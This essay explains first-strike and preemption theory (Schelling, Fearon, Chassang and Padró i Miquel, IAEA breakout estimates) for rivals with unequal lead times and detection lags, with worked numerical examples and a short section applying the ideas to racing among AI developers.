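# Racing to Deploy First When Rivals Need Different Amounts of Time to Prepare

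## What changes when one rival can prepare faster than the other?

A race to move first can begin when each of two rivals expects to gain by acting first and suspects that the other does too. The rivals may be states considering an attack or companies considering a product launch. American strategists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s, when they feared a surprise nuclear attack. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply parts of it to companies that develop AI and to the governments of the countries where those companies work. Real rivals seldom need the same amount of time to prepare, and the difference affects both what each has to fear and what each can gain by starting early.

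Suppose that two neighbouring states distrust each other and neither has its army ready. One needs three weeks to call up its reserves and move them to the border with their supplies, and the other needs eight. The slower state has an obvious reason to start first, because if it waits until its neighbour starts, its army will still be weeks from ready when the attack comes. The faster state can let its neighbour start first and still finish in time, provided that it notices within five weeks. But the faster state also has an opportunity that its neighbour lacks, because it can start today and soon face an opponent who cannot yet fight properly. The slower state knows this and has to plan for it, even if the faster one has no such intention.

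### The stages of a move

Any move of this kind begins with a decision, which may leave no trace outside a few offices. Preparation follows and is much harder to hide. The rival may detect the move early in the preparation or only when the attack hits. Execution, meaning the attack or launch itself, comes after preparation. Its effect may follow within minutes, as with a missile, or build up over months.

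The two most important periods in this sequence are *lead time* and *detection lag*. Lead time is how long a side needs between deciding to prepare a move and being able to carry it out. Detection lag is the time between a rival starting to prepare and the other side finding out. The three weeks and eight weeks in the example are lead times, and little can be concluded from them without also knowing the detection lags. A state that needs three weeks but learns of its neighbour's preparations only in the seventh week has lost most of the benefit of being faster.

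Lead time also depends on how much preparation a side has already done. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, the most visible signs of a coming attack are large troop deployments and supply movements, which often begin weeks or months ahead. Once an attacker has finished them, it can strike almost whenever it likes and can conceal the last steps. An army that needed eight weeks to prepare in March may need only a day in June. Observers also can't tell from preparations alone whether a state plans to attack, because a state that fears attack calls up its reserves too.

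Rivals can differ in how long they take to detect each other's preparations, as well as in how long they take to prepare. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a totalitarian state could hide the size and position of its forces far better than a Western democracy could. The rival that prepares faster may therefore be slower to detect what the other is doing.

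In arms control, *breakout time* is the time a party needs to go from breaking a limit to having the forbidden capability. The usual example is Iran, where "breakout" refers to making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, as in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment machines and uranium stockpile so that this would take at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran went past the limits from 2019, and in March 2022 an American official put the time at as little as one week.

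Uranium alone does not make a weapon, however. American officials estimated in 2015, and again in 2022, that Iran would need about a year for the remaining engineering. Iran could do that work while enriching uranium, so the total time is roughly that of the longer task. Iran's breakout time had therefore fallen from a year to a week while the estimated time to a finished weapon had hardly changed. In 2023 the top American general gave a shorter estimate of "several months" for a weapon, without explaining his assumptions. The one-year uranium estimate also assumed that Iran would use the plants it had declared to inspectors. A secret plant would have lengthened the detection lag, leaving other countries less time to respond.

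*First-move advantage* is how much better it is to move first than to move second. A state can have a large first-move advantage in a war it would much rather avoid, because the comparison is not with peace. In *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, the possible gain ranges from the difference between victory and defeat to a somewhat less damaging war. The advantage can also wear off. The strategic theorist Colin Gray warned in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) that an attacker who does not succeed quickly loses the benefit of the initiative as the enemy recovers.

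### Preemption and preventive attack

*Preemption* means moving now in the belief that the rival is about to move. The standard example is the Six-Day War of June 1967, which Israel began with a surprise attack that destroyed much of its neighbours' air forces because it expected them to launch a joint assault. Clear cases are very rare. RAND described this one as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century, and some scholars dispute even that.

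A *preventive attack* is an attack made now because the rival will be stronger later, even though the rival is not about to act. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, because it feared what Iraq might do years later with nuclear weapons. Gray called preventive war "a war of discretion", whereas a state that preempts faces an enemy that has already decided to fight.

Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in what the attacker expects of the enemy, and so in what the attacker needs to know. The hard part of preemption, as RAND explains, is judging whether the enemy has really committed itself to using forces it already has, whereas the hard part of a preventive attack is forecasting forces that do not exist yet. Both kinds of attack can feel urgent. Israel's leaders felt hurried in 1981 because they thought that only an immediate strike could stop a danger still years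 away.

A gap in preparation time affects the preemptive and preventive motives differently. The further off an enemy attack is, the weaker the case for preempting it, since a state can always preempt later if things get worse. A short lead time strengthens this case for waiting, because the faster side can decide later than the slower side. It does much less to weaken the preventive motive, because a state that expects to lose its speed advantage next year has a reason to act now, however large that advantage is today.

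### Crisis stability and the ability to strike back

Strategists say a confrontation has *crisis stability* when neither side gains, or believes it would gain, by moving first in a crisis. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, proposed a narrower definition in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013): a crisis is stable if neither side has or sees a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. This definition leaves out deliberate wars of conquest and focuses on the danger that rivals who would both prefer peace might frighten each other into war.

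Acton also sorted the things that a state can do about this fear by the time they take.

| Time needed | What a frightened state can do | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons first | No state has done so out of this fear, though Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied on it |
| Hours to days | Raise the alert level and disperse forces | China's defence minister ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969, fearing a Soviet attack |
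| Months to years | Move existing weapons | The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly from such fears |
| Years | Build more weapons, or weapons that are harder to destroy | Nuclear states built missiles that move by road or submarine |

Acton treated all of these responses as one phenomenon on different timescales. This usefully corrects the picture of two leaders with their fingers on buttons, because most of the responses are preparations. Dispersing bombers and submarines makes them harder to destroy, but it can also alarm the opponent, and it raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Hardware is not the only source of instability. Acton listed emotion, bad advice and miscalculation among the causes that the mathematical models of the Cold War left out because they were hard to quantify.

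*Second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after being hit, does the most to steady such a confrontation. Wohlstetter insisted that this is different from owning many weapons. He calculated that, against an enemy with ten thousand missiles, even a well-sheltered bomber would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter such an enemy. To strike back, a force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the first blow, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

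A country that takes too long to prepare its missiles may lose them before it can launch. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Colby and Gerson, recalled that the United States gave up its Atlas and Titan missiles because fuelling them could take longer than a Soviet missile needed to arrive, so even detecting an attack at the moment of launch could have been too late. The replacements were solid-fuel Minuteman missiles, which could launch quickly from hardened silos, and Polaris missiles on submarines that experts then thought impossible to find. Polaris made speed less important because a submarine that survived an attack could retaliate later.

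Following this reasoning, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, surprised some senators by telling them he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its retaliatory forces invulnerable. He explained that the Soviets could not consider attacking unless they thought they were open to attack.

### Being able to wait and wanting to wait

*Safe waiting* means holding back while still able to answer a rival's move before it takes effect. A side's ability to do this depends on lead times, detection lags and whether it can survive a blow. Being able to wait safely is separate from wanting to, and there are historical examples of each without the other.

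In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt, although waiting was dangerous. RAND attributes the decision to the political damage an attack would have done abroad, which outweighed the considerable military advantage of striking first. Conversely, a state that nobody threatens may still attack because its victim is weak. RAND calls this opportunistic aggression and distinguishes it from both preemption and prevention.

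Even Schelling, the theorist most associated with stability, did not always recommend calm. According to the 2026 essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he sent President Kennedy a memo during the 1961 Berlin crisis proposing that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk, with the destruction of targets only incidental. The United States had promised to defend a city deep inside enemy territory, and it could not keep that promise just by being safe at home. According to the same essay, stability theory also rests on an oversimplified history, in which Schelling and his colleagues blamed earlier wars on surprise attacks and arms races.

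### What "first" could mean for AI

An *AI developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is an organisation that trains AI models on very large amounts of data and decides who may use them. *Deployment* means putting an AI system to real use. A developer can release a model to the public, or use it only inside the company for research, including research on the next model. A state can use a system for intelligence, cyber operations or its armed forces, with or without telling anyone.

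Rivals learn of a public release on the day it happens, whereas internal use may stay hidden for months and state use for years. An AI developer's lead time also differs from an army's because part of it is a choice. It includes training the model, securing enough computers to run it, and testing whether it is safe, and fear of a rival can lead the developer to cut that testing short.

A company might want to be first because customers who build their products around one model may be slow to switch, and because early revenue helps pay for the next round of training. If a model speeds up research, the developer that uses it first might also pull further ahead. A government may want better intelligence or stronger cyber defences before a rival has them, and it may fear that a foreign power with a large enough lead could dictate terms to everyone else. These reasons can apply even when waiting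 puts no one in danger. For example, a developer that could match a competitor's release within weeks might still launch early for the money.

Several questions need answers before the example of the two armies can be applied to AI. Logic can explain why a side that prefers peace would ever strike first, when the faster side can let its rival take the first step, and how long it should hold back if waiting also improves its own move. History can show what states did when their armies needed different amounts of time to mobilise, and how the faster ones behaved once their lead began to shrink. For AI, it is unclear whether a developer whose rival launches first loses anything it could not win back by launching later. People also disagree about whether a leading company would slow down if it could, whether the United States could do so without China overtaking it, and whether threats or an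 agreement could make waiting safe for both countries.

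## Why would a side that prefers peace strike first?

Thomas Schelling introduced a problem about nuclear war with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Either man could then fire in self-defence at someone who had no wish to fire.

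Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear can build up in this way between two calm, calculating players. Each side would start with a reason to attack that is too slight to act on by itself, and thinking about the other's fear would strengthen that reason until both attacked. He concluded that whether this happens depends on how the two sides make their decisions. He reprinted the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

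In Schelling's first model, a simple game, each side scores 1 for peace. A side that succeeds in a surprise attack scores *h*, which is less than 1, and its victim scores −*h*. If both attack at once, each scores 0. Schelling then gives each side a known probability, *P*, of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, by accident, or because it secretly likes war better than its scores indicate.

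Suppose *h* is 0.5 and a side's rival has a 20 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason. Staying peaceful is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the side stays peaceful. The rival can do the same calculation, so neither side has to fear an attack beyond the original 20 per cent risk. If the chance is 60 per cent, staying peaceful is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2, so the side attacks. The rival can predict this and attacks too.

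Peace fails when *P*, the chance that a side will attack irrationally, reaches 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a surprise attack. If *h* is 0.5, peace survives any *P* below 50 per cent, but if *h* is 0.9, peace fails at 10 per cent. The danger of attack either stays where it was or jumps to certainty. A high enough *P* on one side is sufficient to cause that jump, even if everyone knows that the other side would never attack irrationally.

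Schelling noticed that the ability to surprise a rival can hurt the side that has it. If the frightened side in the 60 per cent case could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking, so it would stay peaceful and expect a payoff of 0.1. Because it can achieve surprise, both sides attack and it gets 0. Schelling advised such a side to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even to pay for a better warning system for the rival. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

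### How fear can compound

Fear grows step by step if a side reacts to danger by becoming more likely to attack without ever deciding to. The householder's hand may shake more as the burglar looks more nervous. A committee whose members have different thresholds may move closer to a majority for war. Schelling's main example was a warning system. Operators who insist on strong evidence may miss a real attack, while those who act on weak evidence may mistake seagulls for bombers and retaliate for an attack that never happened. A side that fears a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence, which makes it more dangerous to its rival and gives the rival reason to do the same.

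Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point of increase it sees in the other's. If an accident adds 1 point to one side's chance, the increases settle at about 1.3 points for that side and 0.7 for its rival. If each side instead responds with 1.2 points for every point, the increases never settle. They settle only if the two responses multiplied together come to less than 1, so a calm side that responds with 0.5 can make up for a jumpy one that responds with 1.5.

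In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the historian Benjamin Wilson traces this reasoning to Schelling's early work on models of the national economy. He points out that each side in the warning model adjusts to the other's current chance of attacking as if it were fixed, without working out how its rival will respond. Schelling got his spiral by dropping the foresight he had given the players in his first game.

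The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström later showed how fear can compound between players who do have foresight. In their model, from *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), neither side is sure what the other wants. Nearly every possible rival would prefer that neither side arm, but there is a very small chance of meeting one that will arm whatever happens. Under their assumptions, that chance is enough to make an arms race certain.

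*Causes of War*, a survey of the theory by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), applies the idea to surprise attack and calls the result the Hobbesian trap. In an invented example that fits their conditions, two sides share something worth 100, so peace gives each of them 50. Each side loses 20 in a war, whoever wins. Striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent and leaves its rival with a 20 per cent chance. Attacking a peaceful rival therefore brings 60 on average, which is 10 more than peace. If the rival is also attacking, a side gets 30 on average by attacking and 0 by not attacking.

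Starting a war also has a cost for each side, perhaps in conscience or lost allies, and its rival does not know how large this is. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 29. A side whose cost is below 10 will attack whatever it expects its rival to do, and the chance of facing such a rival is about 10 per cent. Given that risk, attacking is worth about 12 more than staying peaceful, before subtracting the cost, so sides with costs between 10 and 12 attack as well. That raises the chance of facing an attacker to 19 per cent, so sides with costs up to about 14 also attack. After 15 rounds of this reasoning every possible side attacks, although about nine in ten would not have attacked a rival they were sure would stay peaceful.

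The trap depends heavily on the range of possible costs. If they run from 8 to 50, the same reasoning raises the chance that a side attacks from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent and no further, because some possible rivals are now so averse to war that they would not attack even if they were sure of being attacked. Fear makes attack certain only if striking first brings a large advantage, neither side can see the other's motives, and no possible rival is that reluctant.

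Talking and visible restraint can both help. In the arms-race version, talks can bring the chance of a race close to zero if truly aggressive types are rare enough. In the attack version, a side can reassure its rival by declining to mobilise, though it suffers badly if the rival turns out to be aggressive. With costs between 8 and 29, where war was certain without this option, an outcome in which only about 15 per cent of sides mobilise becomes possible.

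Fear also doesn't explain some confrontations. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that each side's mistrust increases the other's when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. When conflict would be very destructive, the danger is that each side may push forward because it expects the other to back down. A show of peaceful intentions may then encourage the rival to push harder.

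### When neither side can trust a deal

The political scientist James Fearon showed that a first-move advantage can prevent peace even between rivals who know everything about each other. He imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the agreement, and a gunslinger who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

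*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) expresses this as a condition on two states, A and B, that dispute something they could divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. A's chance of winning a war is *p*f if A strikes first and *p*s if B does, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, in the same units. A will keep to a deal only if its share is at least *p*f − *c*A, because it could get that by attacking. B will keep to it only if A's share is at most *p*s + *c*B. Both conditions can hold only if *p*f − *p*s, which is how much striking first, rather than second, raises A's chance of winning, does not exceed *c*A + *c*B.

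Suppose that A wins with a chance of 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.40 if B does, and that war costs each side 0.10 of what is at stake. A needs a share of at least 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. B can expect 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 from attacking, so it will not let A have more than 0.50. No division satisfies both, because striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.25, which is more than the combined costs of 0.20. If war costs each side 0.15, A needs at least 0.50 and B will let it have up to 0.55, so neither side gains by attacking if A's share is in that range.

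Even in the first case, both states would prefer some deals to war. If they attack at the same moment with equal chances, each expects 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and an even split would give them both more. But no one can enforce the deal, so A could get 0.55 by breaking it and striking first, and B knows this.

The result holds only when striking first improves the chance of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of safe deals shrinks but never disappears. If modern weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, the range may even widen, because states that care most about survival will want to avoid that risk.

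Fearon doubted that his condition explains many wars on its own, and preemptive wars are rare. Europe's leaders in 1914 had already lived at peace with the same weapons that supposedly made striking first irresistible. Fearon thought a first-move advantage was more likely to worsen other causes of war by narrowing the range of agreements both sides would accept. In the example with costs of 0.15, the safe range is only 0.05 wide, so a small misjudgement of the other side's strength could put a proposal outside it.

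He was also sceptical of Schelling's spiral. If two states would each attack only because the other might, he expected them to avoid war by talking, and he cited an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström's work partly reconciles these views. Rational rivals who don't know each other's motives can attack out of fear, and talking can often prevent this, but a rival who would attack regardless has an incentive to sound peaceful.

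### Temptation and fear

A side may attack because its rival looks like easy prey or because it is afraid of being the prey itself. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, built a model that keeps these motives apart. Two armed groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a war that ends the game. Four values describe what each group can expect:

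| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | The group attacks first, while its rival is peaceful |
| W | Both attack at the same time |
| S | The group is peaceful and its rival attacks |
| V | Peace lasts |

F is always larger than W, and W is larger than S. V is the sum of the benefits of peace over time, with later benefits counting for less. If peace brings 5 a year and each year counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, V is 100.

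The *predatory motive* is F − V, the gain from attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The *preemptive motive* is W − S, the gain from attacking rather than being caught unprepared when the rival attacks.

If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. Peace can last if V is at least F for both groups. This is true however bad S is, because neither group expects an attack in a peaceful equilibrium.

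Chassang and Padró i Miquel then made the groups slightly unsure of what peace is currently worth, so each makes its own estimate and the two estimates differ a little. A group whose estimate is only just high enough for peace must worry that its rival's estimate fell just short. This worry persists even when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate, and it makes peace harder to sustain. Peace now requires that the product of the two groups' V − F exceed the product of their W − S, and that V still be larger than F for both.

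Suppose two equally armed groups each get V = 100 from peace and F = 90 from a surprise attack, and a group that is attacked does W − S = 20 worse if it waited than if it attacked too. With exact knowledge they can live in peace, because 100 is more than 90, but with slight uncertainty they cannot, because (V − F)² = 100 is less than (W − S)² = 400.

Attacking leaves a group 10 worse off if its rival would have stayed peaceful, and 20 better off if the rival attacks. The group will therefore tolerate a risk of attack of up to one in three before it strikes first. But when both estimates are on the borderline, each group thinks the other is about as likely as not to attack, so both attack. For unequal groups, the product condition amounts to requiring that the risks the two can tolerate add up to more than 100 per cent.

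### Why inequality can calm fear

Now suppose one group is much stronger. Its F rises to 95, because a surprise attack is more likely to succeed, while the weaker group's F falls to 60. Suppose W − S also falls to 5 for both. The products are 5 × 40 = 200 and 5 × 5 = 25, so peace survives. The stronger group can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of attack and the weaker one 89 per cent, which add up to well over 100 per cent.

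W − S can shrink for both groups because the timing of the war hardly changes its result. The stronger group will probably win even if its rival strikes first, and the weaker group will probably lose even if it gets in the first blow. Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with a formula in which a group's chance of winning is its share of all the weapons, after counting a first striker's weapons for more and its victim's for less. If a first strike doubles the attacker's effective weapons and halves the victim's, the formula gives these figures:

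| Weapons, stronger to weaker | Stronger group's chance of winning if it strikes first | What the stronger group loses if its rival strikes first, compared with both attacking at once | What the weaker group loses in the same situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 80% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 10 to 1 | 98% | 19 points | 7 points |
| 100 to 1 | Almost 100% | 3 points | Less than 1 point |

As the gap grows, both sides become less afraid, but the stronger group's chance of winning by surprise keeps rising. If both groups had exact knowledge, there would be no fear to reduce, so inequality could only make peace harder by adding to the stronger group's temptation to strike first. Inequality therefore helps only if it removes more fear than it adds temptation. If the stronger group's F were 99.5 instead of 95, the first product would fall to 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is less than 25, and peace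 would fail.

The weaker group also has to keep some weapons. Once its rival is overwhelmingly strong, almost nothing restrains the rival except the damage the weaker group can still do after a surprise attack. Suppose victory is worth 110 to the stronger group and peace is worth 100. If the surviving weapons can do damage worth 15, attacking brings only 95, so the stronger group prefers peace. If the weaker group disarms, attacking brings 110, and peace fails even with exact knowledge. A much smaller arsenal can provide this modest form of second-strike capability.

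Adding weapons equally on both sides makes every war worse, which reduces the temptation to attack, but it may hurt the victim of a surprise attack most and so increase the fear of being attacked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that guns could make peace less stable while nuclear weapons make it more stable, since after a nuclear war it would hardly matter who had fired first.

*Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008) finds that missile defences make a country less afraid of a surprise attack but also more tempted to attack, because they protect it from retaliation. When both countries care enough about the future, the added temptation usually outweighs the reduced fear. An alliance whose members help a country only if someone else attacks it first does better, because it reduces the country's fear without increasing its temptation to attack. This works only if the allies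 can tell who started the war.

### Applying the model to lead times

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model is about stocks of weapons. In the model, an attack needs no preparation, and neither group can watch the other prepare. Applying it to lead times is therefore an inference, and the comparison only partly holds.

Like the stronger group, an army that can mobilise in three weeks when its neighbour needs eight has more to gain from attacking early and less to fear from starting late. But the slower army differs from the weaker group, which has little reason to preempt because it would probably lose anyway. Once mobilised, the slower army may be just as strong as the faster one, so starting first could decide the war, and that army may still have a strong motive to preempt.

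Suppose that V − F is again 5 for the faster side and 40 for the slower one, but that W − S is 30 for the slower side. If the faster side notices preparations early, it might lose only 2 from a rival's head start. The products are 5 × 40 = 200 and 2 × 30 = 60, so peace holds. If it notices too late to catch up, it might lose 20. The second product rises to 600, and peace fails even though the faster side is just as fast. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a short lead time reduces fear only when the faster side detects preparations early enough to use it.

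## When can the faster side safely wait?

Call the faster army in the opening example A, with its lead time of three weeks, and the slower one B, with eight. If B starts preparing today, it can attack in eight weeks. A finds out only after its detection lag, and then needs its own lead time to get ready. A can therefore let B start first as long as

A's detection lag + A's lead time < B's lead time.

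With a lag of two weeks, A is ready after 2 + 3 = 5 weeks, three weeks before B. With a lag of six weeks, A needs 6 + 3 = 9 weeks, so B can attack a week before A's army is ready. The five-week limit on A's lag in the opening example is the difference between the two lead times. A gains as much from noticing a week earlier as from mobilising a week faster.

### Why speed cannot protect both sides

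B can apply the same test to itself. Its own lag plus eight weeks would have to come to less than A's three, which is impossible even if B learns of A's preparations the moment they begin. Different numbers would not help. For both sides to be safe, both of these would have to be true:

- A's lag + A's lead time < B's lead time
- B's lag + B's lead time < A's lead time

Adding the two conditions cancels both lead times and leaves A's lag + B's lag < 0. A lag can't be negative, because nobody can notice preparations that have not begun, so the two conditions cannot both hold. Fast reaction therefore protects at most one side, always the one with the shorter lead time. It may protect neither side, as when both armies need five weeks and whichever starts second also finishes second.

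This reasoning assumes that preparing a defense takes as long as preparing an attack, and that the attack comes as soon as the attacker is ready. Where defending is quicker, both sides may be able to wait. Suppose each army can man its border forts in one week and notices the other's preparations within a week. Each is then ready to defend itself within two weeks of the other starting to prepare, and the other's attack takes at least three. Geography can have the same effect. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted on the blog Isegoria in *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling imagined the European powers of 1914 as islands with a hundred miles of rough water between them. A country that saw its enemy loading troopships could have attacked the ships at sea or fought on the beaches, with its own supplies close behind.

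Without such help, B can't protect itself by reacting to A. It can instead build forces that survive a first strike, hide its preparations, shorten its lead time, start early, or seek an agreement. Hiding preparations, shortening the lead time and starting early all make A less safe. If B cuts its lead time from eight weeks to four, the five weeks A needs are too long. If B hides its first four weeks of work, A's lag grows from two weeks to six. If B starts early and A takes the work for routine, A has to make up the head start. Forces that survive a first strike don't reduce A's ability to wait, and an agreement need not either.

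### How the faster side can be wrong about its safety

Suppose A calculates that it has three weeks to spare. It can rely on that margin only if it can see B's preparations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons, lists ways of defeating its inspectors in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A state can falsify its accounts, borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are present, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. It can also take material in small amounts over many months. A's average lag is a poor guide to this danger. If there is an 80 per cent chance that A will notice after two weeks and a 20 per cent chance that it will take six, the average is 2.8 weeks, which is well below five, but A would still be too late one time in five.

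B may also have a hidden head start. If it has already done four of its eight weeks of work without A realising, only four remain, and A needs five even if it notices the rest as quickly as before. The IAEA allows for such a head start when it estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and made and tested all the other parts. On that basis, it estimates seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds of either, one to three months from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

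*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a rule that the time the agency allows itself for detection should roughly match these estimates. That is a weak standard for the waiting condition, because a detection lag equal to the rival's lead time leaves no time to respond. In practice a little time remains, since the estimates leave out moving the material and assembling the device. But a government that relied on such inspections alone would often have to respond after the rival had finished its device.

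The time A's government takes to decide also counts against its margin. Four weeks of deliberation would use up its three spare weeks. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described this difficulty in a 1961 article. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected a violator to ask whether it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. An injured government may hesitate to disrupt other policies that look more promising than punishing a past violation, and public anger fades.

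Writing forty years later, Brad Roberts added disputes over evidence as a source of delay. In the Reagan years the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many of its friends, who trusted its later accusations less. Roberts also observed that governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it. Those that do not feel threatened have little reason to hurry. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance. A side that needs its allies' consent before it responds should therefore allow time for their deliberations as well as its own.

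A prompt response must also undo what the rival has gained. Iklé distinguished measures that restore the earlier military balance from measures that go further and punish. Restoration may be enough to keep A safe, but it gives B little reason not to try. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of escaping detection and gaining 50, and A restores the earlier balance if it detects the attempt. Trying is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 to B on average, and B loses nothing if it fails. To deter B, A would have to make it lose more than about 21 when it fails. Iklé had already argued in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters only a violator who expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. He warned that punishment would require the injured side to make a double sacrifice by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

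Finally, B's first move must not destroy A's means of responding. If B can wreck the railway junctions through which A's reserves travel, A can't use its three-week lead time to estimate how long it would need after an attack. This condition can conflict with the need to see the rival's preparations. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that mutual inspection also lets each side learn where the other's forces are and when they are out of action. Hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large part of the B-36 bomber fleet, then the main American means of retaliation. An enemy with inspectors at the airfields would have known exactly when it had a few days to attack with less risk of retaliation. A force that depends on being hard to find cannot be fully open to inspection, so each side may have to accept a longer detection lag to keep its force more secure.

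### Acting on a doubtful warning

Evidence usually accumulates during a detection lag, and A has to decide how much is enough to act on before it knows the truth. Suppose that A would lose 100 if it were caught unready, and that mobilising would prevent this loss but use up 5 whether or not the threat is real. Mobilising is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack, multiplied by 100, is more than 5, so A should act on any warning that has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true.

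At that threshold, nineteen out of twenty mobilisations will be false alarms. Mobilising still breaks even, because twenty mobilisations cost 100, the same as the one attack they prevent. If mobilising would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The threshold also rises if mobilising might frighten B into war. A 2 per cent chance that a needless mobilisation provokes a war costing 100 raises it from 5 to about 7 per cent.

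Striking first on a warning requires far stronger evidence than mobilising does. Schelling weighed the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from failing to attack. Suppose attacking a rival that meant no harm causes a loss of 100, and failing to strike before a real attack causes a loss of 25. Striking is then the better choice only if the probability of a real attack is above 80 per cent, because 0.8 × 25 equals 0.2 × 100. When the probability is between 5 and 80 per cent, a side that can mobilise and then hold its position has a useful response, while a side that can only strike or do nothing has to do nothing.

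A warning is therefore only as useful as the actions it allows. Most sensible precautions should already be in place. The rest, such as putting crews on duty around the clock, grounding civilian aircraft to make radar readings clearer, or keeping more bombers in the air, work only for a short time. Schelling worried that an enemy might see the bombers take off and wait until they ran out of fuel. The United States would then have to either attack or become more vulnerable than before, with tired crews and empty tanks. He concluded that a country should choose an emergency posture it can keep up for a long time, even if that posture is less effective at its peak. It should also work out beforehand what it would demand of its rival during the few days when it is ready, so that it can safely stand down afterwards.

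Israel had the same problem. Most of its army were civilian reservists, and calling them up took so many people from their jobs that the country could not stay mobilised indefinitely. A false alarm can therefore cost much more than the mobilisation itself. A rival that can stay ready longer can use repeated scares to exhaust the faster side, which then no longer has its three-week lead time.

### Surviving the blow instead of outrunning it

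Schelling described two ways a country can avoid losing its retaliatory force to a surprise attack. It can prevent the surprise, or it can prevent the destruction even if the surprise succeeds. Radar and satellites help prevent surprise by giving missiles and aircraft a few minutes to leave the ground. Buried silos, submarines and mobile launchers help the force survive an attack. Warning and protection are partial substitutes, so a country with more of one needs less of the other. They also compete for the same money.

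Schelling thought speed was the more dangerous thing to rely on. A force that can launch within fifteen minutes may deter very well, but after an ambiguous warning its commanders have only minutes to decide whether to risk launching on a false alarm or waiting through a real attack. Even a known habit of caution can do harm in a crisis, because an enemy may expect to be able to strike first.

Survivability also reassures the other side. If the enemy knows that American forces can wait out an ambiguous warning, it has less reason to fear a hasty American launch and can take a few minutes to check its own alarms. Schelling called this "double security". If both countries have such forces, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait", which they cannot do if they depend on reacting quickly. One country's submarines do not become easier to find when the other country has submarines too, whereas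 reacting quickly is an advantage only for the country that reacts faster.

Large forces can provide some of the same security. In *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to deter one, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target:

| Missiles the defender starts with | Missiles the attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
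|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | More than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | 3 |

When two rivals have 200 missiles each, one of them needs only a small secret addition before a first strike could succeed, but with 800 each it would have to triple its arsenal before anyone reacted. A large arsenal gives the defender time as well as protection, so a country that has one can wait safely even if it would take years to notice a few dozen hidden missiles. Schelling's example assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, without checking which targets it has already hit, and he warned against treating such a simple duel as a general argument for arms races.

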